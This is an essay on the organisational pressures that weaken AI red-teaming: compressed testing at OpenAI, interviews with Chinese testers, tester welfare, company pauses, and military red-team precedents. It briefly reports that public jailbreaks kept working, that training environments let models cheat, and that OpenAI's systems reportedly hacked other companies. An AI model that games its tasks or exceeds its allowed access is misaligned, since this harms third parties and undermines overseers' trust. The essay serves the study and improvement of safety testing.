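A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which was responsible for the GPT-4o tests, told the Post that a week had been enough to complete them, though he admitted that the timing was "squeezed". His team had rehearsed for a few weeks beforehand and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with the company's leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version if the tests turned up anything alarming.

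The fallback was a good idea because it let the company act on a bad result without missing its deadline. But the team had to warn the advisers that they would have little time to review the results. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" and promised to allow more time in future.

Less than a year later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to test its models. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, who also described fewer resources and less thorough tests, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers had days for the newer o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One tester called this "reckless" in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

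OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints that it then developed further. The company answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

Most of the critics were anonymous, but METR complained openly. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's statement that it had evaluated o3 in "a relatively short time". METR had used only simple software to help the model carry out tasks, and expected that more elicitation effort could produce higher scores.

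Testing that lasts only a few days can still involve a lot of work. Ten people working full time for two days put in about 160 hours, slightly more than Anthropic's 2023 biology project took. GPT-4's six months also overstate the time spent on testing alone, because OpenAI was still developing safeguards during part of that period.

A short test can't include much of a test-fix-retest cycle. If testing takes five working days, a repair takes another five and a retest takes three, the cycle lasts 13 working days. A team that gets the model a week before launch has to ask for a delay or let the product ship without a retest.

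### Interviews with 17 people in China

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) looked at these pressures from the testers' side in *Organization Matters*. They interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI systems or worked closely with those who did. They found the first participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to introduce others. The group included company testers, contractors, engineers who did some testing, a product manager, an outside expert on crisis management and five university researchers.

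The researchers used the first two interviews partly to improve the questions. The other 15 were all online and lasted 46 minutes on average. The researchers labelled the transcripts with 266 codes and grouped these into themes, including three patterns that made red-teaming less effective.

First, late findings meet resistance. Eleven participants described red-teaming that began after developers had built the software, and four described cases where it began just before public release. By then a serious finding may mean expensive changes and a missed deadline. One participant tested a virtual try-on app for make-up and clothes that at first fell short of Apple's App Store standards. She said her colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides.

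Two contractors described managers who wanted the defenders, known as the blue team, to win. On the fifth day of one test, a contractor's boss hinted that a blue team win would "avoid a lot of potential trouble later on". The other contractor's team found a way into a weather-prediction system, paused the sensors that fed it and produced false disaster reports. The leadership at first thought the reports might make good promotional material for social media, but later became furious and ordered the team to stop. The flaw was in the system's architecture, and the defenders could not fix it.

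The second pattern is testing only to the regulator's minimum, which Ren and colleagues call "organizational mediocracy". The crisis expert, who tested a government chatbot, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would use any of those terms. At a social media company, four people divided up a similar list and discussed only the words on it. Checking for listed words is easy, but a chatbot can give dangerous advice without using any of them. An engineer at an online shopping company said regulators were unlikely to single her company out, so it would "aim to be the second least" compliant.

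The third is inertia, the habits that form when testers work closely with developers. One researcher said that testers who know how a model was trained look for flaws along the same lines and become less creative. The crisis expert's manager, by contrast, told the team to use its imagination and avoid attacks already described online, assuming engineers would have fixed them. That was risky, since public jailbreaks still worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

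Experts can also be a poor substitute for users. Psychologists helped a company with an AI therapy product, but the standard questionnaires they knew confused or irritated people when a chatbot asked them. The company did respond well when a test user showed signs of distress during testing. Staff offered to talk in person and arranged for a counsellor to follow up.

The study has clear limits. All the participants worked in one country, where official keyword lists shape much of the testing. Their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience. The five academics may never have dealt with a product launch. Recruiting through acquaintances also tends to bring in people with similar jobs and views. Both accounts of managers favouring the defenders came from contractors, and the paper gives only their side.

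The interviews are good evidence of these pressures and how they work, but they can't show how common the pressures are in China, let alone at the few companies that build the most capable models.

### Small teams, scarce computing power and lost knowledge

Ren and colleagues describe one project in which six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another in which the red team consisted of four part-time interns. Other participants worked in larger teams, one of 50 people and one of 20 to 30, so Ren and colleagues overstate the pattern when they call red teams "consistently small". A small team can also do well, since finding one flaw usually takes fewer people than building the system. Rank is a greater difficulty than size, because interns who find a flaw in the architecture have to persuade the people who designed it, and those people may later decide whether to hire them.

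Testers also need computing power to run automated attacks many thousands of times and to retrain a model to see what it can do. The engineer at the shopping company thought leaders such as Microsoft and Baidu could spare processors for security, while companies trying to catch up put theirs into the product. This was her impression of other firms, and OpenAI's record suggests that being ahead isn't enough to ensure testers get the computing power they need.

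Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the company never gave its Superalignment team the share it had promised for work on the most dangerous kind of AI. Superalignment was not a red team, but a red team would compete for the same processors. The Decoder describes a similar shortfall in testing. OpenAI had committed to retraining models to check for dangerous abilities, but according to the Financial Times it had done so only with older, less capable ones. The company answered that no standard required such retraining and that it documented its methods openly.

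The Superalignment team also shows how a company can lose knowledge. Its two leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the team's work to other parts of the company. Former members may still remember what they tried and why it failed, but nobody has the job of passing it on. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research on AI ethics teams, which similarly found that reorganisations broke up useful relationships and disrupted the organisation's memory.

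Ordinary turnover does this more slowly. Suppose a quarter of a red team leaves each year, and each person is equally likely to go. Any given member then has a 42 per cent chance of still being there after three years (0.75^3). If only one person understood a particular flaw, there is a 58 per cent chance that nobody on the team still does. If two people understood it and they leave independently, the chance falls to about 33 per cent. In a reorganisation they may well leave together, so a second person gives much less protection.

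### The strain on testers

Most of the participants' companies offered no formal psychological support. One contractor told Ren and colleagues that testers had to look after their own mental health. A researcher compared labelling harmful material to spending an hour or two in a psychological experiment. Participants found images and video especially hard.

At the shopping company, managers gradually moved tests for AI-generated pornography from men to women. Men who were uncomfortable with the work had changed jobs or left, and managers saw women as less likely to quit. Before resigning, one male tester said the work was damaging his sex life. The account comes mainly from one woman on the team, and only two of the 17 participants were women, so we can't assume this is normal. But it shows how a company can appear to solve a staffing problem while shifting the harm to people who are less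 likely to complain.

Researchers have warned about risks to testers' mental health more than they have measured them. Majumdar and colleagues cite work suggesting that testers can suffer both from the harmful content and from having to think like an attacker, which may also make them less productive. Ren and colleagues compare testers to social media moderators, many of whom have reported post-traumatic stress disorder after long exposure to violent or discriminatory posts.

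Comparing testers with content moderators is useful but inexact. A moderator may see far more material in a day, but a tester has to think up the request that produces it and then try to make the answer worse. One participant in a study by Ren and colleagues felt that he was adding to his colleagues' distress. The researchers asked about such experiences but didn't measure symptoms, so their study can't be used to estimate a rate of illness or to tell which kind of work does the most damage. Companies already have enough reason to limit exposure and pay for counselling.

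### When companies put product work on hold

Several cases now show that commercial pressure does not always win, though readers of the earlier sections might conclude that it does. Jan Leike, one of the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, came close to saying so when he resigned, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

In early April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, took some researchers off model training, and paused development of most new features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their old jobs, and most had met them by early summer. The effort began months before the company knew about that summer's cybersecurity incidents, though people sometimes describe it as a response to them because Anthropic disclosed the transfer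 on 31 August.

That April, Anthropic also froze all changes to the environments it used to train its models, for roughly a month. It had been producing new ones faster than its staff and software could check them. During the freeze, it found problems, such as broken tasks or tasks a model could cheat on, in more than 10 per cent of the environments in use, and it put those environments back only after fixing them.

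Anthropic must have given up some new features and some speed by making these decisions, so they are fairly strong evidence against "always". They are weaker evidence that a red team would get the same treatment. The company was worried that well-resourced attackers would target its systems, and theft of a model would hurt it commercially. Reliability matters to customers too. A company may not transfer 150 engineers because of a finding about harm to strangers. The transfer was also temporary, while a red-teaming programme needs people every year.

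Anthropic admits that the effort missed some evaluations, especially those that outside companies ran. The incidents it disclosed in July took place in those outside evaluations.

OpenAI has also restricted and delayed its own models. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described how the company paused employees' access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August, the same week that 15 state attorneys general told the company it might have broken the law when its systems hacked other companies.

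Companies sometimes put safety first, most visibly when the danger could also hurt them. Participants in the CSET workshop discussed making developers liable for harm their models cause, so that more of the dangers would also hurt the developer. Liability would be difficult to apply because harm from a model's output is hard to measure. Even without liability, a company has some commercial reason to test, because customers want a product that works.

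### What went wrong in older red teams

The US military had faced many of these problems decades earlier. In 2003, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the Defense Department's red teams and thought their record "mixed at best". Its report, *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*, lists typical causes of failure, several of which resemble what testers in China described.

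| Cause of failure in 2003 | Closest parallel in the Chinese interviews |
|---|---|
| The team doesn't take its task seriously, and rarely gets a clear objective | Testers gave vague and differing answers when asked whom they were protecting |
| The bureaucracy captures the team, or the team guesses what its sponsor wants | A boss hinted that the defenders should win |
| The team is too far from decisions | Testing began after developers had built the product |
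| The team has too little contact with the people it challenges | None; a researcher thought closeness made testers less creative |
| The team leaks its findings and loses the trust of decision-makers | None |
| The team isn't good enough to be a challenge, perhaps for lack of resources | Four part-time interns made up a whole red team |

The task force thought most of the difficulty was in balancing independence against contact. AI companies face the same trade-off when they decide where to put a red team.

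Organisers of adversarial exercises have long been tempted to let the defenders win. Officials presented Millennium Challenge, a large war game in 2002, as an experiment in which the commander of the opposing force would have some freedom to act. A task force that had heard the commander's concerns concluded that the organisers had arranged events so that free play was impossible. In its view, an experiment can succeed even when the concept it tests fails, as long as someone learns from it.

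A Navy team had been looking since the early 1970s for ways that an enemy might find or attack US submarines carrying nuclear missiles. The task force credited the team's long life to a widely accepted purpose, stable funding, very able staff, detailed access to the submarine programme and freedom to criticise. The team answered to a senior official outside the submarine programme's management who could order corrections. The Navy's own submarine hunters could also use its findings.

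An AI company could copy most of this. If a red team's attacks also help the people who train filters or defend the company's network, more colleagues would object to closing it. But the Navy team's situation is harder to reproduce, because everyone could see why the submarines had to survive and no competitor was about to launch a better submarine. The task force relied on briefings and its members' own experience. It made no systematic comparison with programmes that had the same features but failed, so its list is untested, though informed, judgement.

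### Remedies and the evidence for them

Starting earlier has the widest support. Ren and colleagues recommend red-teaming throughout development, and Majumdar and colleagues suggest starting before anyone has decided to build the system. In 2003, officers from US Joint Forces Command told the Defense Science Board that they needed red teams before people had invested large amounts of money, their egos and their careers in a concept.

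Starting early makes sense because changing a plan takes less work than rebuilding a product. Microsoft's work on Phi-3 and UK AISI's on OpenAI's prototypes show that testers can find flaws early enough for developers to act on them. But nobody in this literature has compared similar projects that started red-teaming early with ones that started late. The task force also warned that a heavy-handed red team could kill a promising idea too soon. Teams that start early still need to test the final version.

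The Navy's programme is a good precedent for a protected budget. OpenAI's promise of computing power is a bad one because, although the promise was specific, outsiders could not check whether the company kept it. A company that wants to protect its red team could report the processor time and skilled hours actually used each quarter, at least to its board. Money alone isn't enough. OpenAI paid to have evaluators waiting in several cities, and they still had only a week.

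Rotation brings in people without the old team's habits. The best evidence comes from a long-running missile defence programme that asked small groups of young officers and civilian engineers to invent ways of defeating US defences. Each mission used different people, who had no special expertise and no classified information about the defences. Over more than a dozen missions, the groups designed countermeasures and often built them, and several worked well enough to demonstrate in flight tests. Even so, the task force couldn't tell whether the programme had much effect on missile defence.

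Newcomers can find real weaknesses but may not have the standing to get them fixed. A sensible arrangement would be a permanent core that knows the system and the engineers, with other members who rotate every few months. Rotation can also limit each person's exposure to disturbing material, but only if the company reduces the total exposure or shares it among more people. Otherwise the company is only choosing who is harmed next, as the managers at the shopping company did.

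Written records protect a programme when people leave, but they don't get flaws fixed. The best evidence is a 2012 audit of the Pentagon's cyber red teams, which attack military networks and weapons systems to find weaknesses. The department's inspector general found that military organisations weren't effectively fixing the flaws these teams reported, or tracking them as an existing instruction required. The organisations agreed to do better.

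More than seven years later, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020) found that the components still weren't doing so consistently. Some hadn't assessed what a flaw could do to their mission, some hadn't set aside resources to repair it, and some hadn't passed the report to the people who needed it. Nobody in the department was responsible for making sure they acted. When the audit came out, 13 of its 14 new recommendations were still open.

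Many flaws went unfixed at the Pentagon even though it had written findings, a rule about tracking them and a promise to improve. This is a strong reason to give someone the power to demand an answer. Each serious finding should have a named owner and a date by which that person must fix it, accept the risk in writing or explain why the finding is wrong. If the date passes, the finding should go to an executive who doesn't run the product. Majumdar and colleagues point out that organisations don't have to address every risk a red team identifies. But a manager who has to sign a refusal will find it harder to hint that the testers should go easy.

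People who are required to respond to warnings can get into the habit of dismissing them. Anthropic found that staff had sometimes approved faulty training environments that its software had correctly flagged, so it is tightening the criteria for rejecting a warning. Having a second person review a sample of the rejections would also help.

Automating routine checks helps most with the shortage of people. Eleven of the testers Ren and colleagues interviewed had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on them, because they found them inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. Even at that time, one of the contractors used ChatGPT to turn a few convincing false stories into many variants, and his outnumbered team began to get ahead of the defenders in its exercises. The tools have improved considerably since then.

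Automation can also spare testers from repeatedly reading the same harmful answers, though somebody usually has to label examples before a tool can recognise them. The greater risk is that a company treats every hour saved as a reason to shorten the schedule. OpenAI defended its shorter tests partly by pointing to automation. If software cuts a five-day set of checks to one day, the company could release the model four days sooner or give testers that time to look for flaws the software can't find. A programme that never gets any of the time saved will gradually become a set of regression tests and a few people who maintain them.
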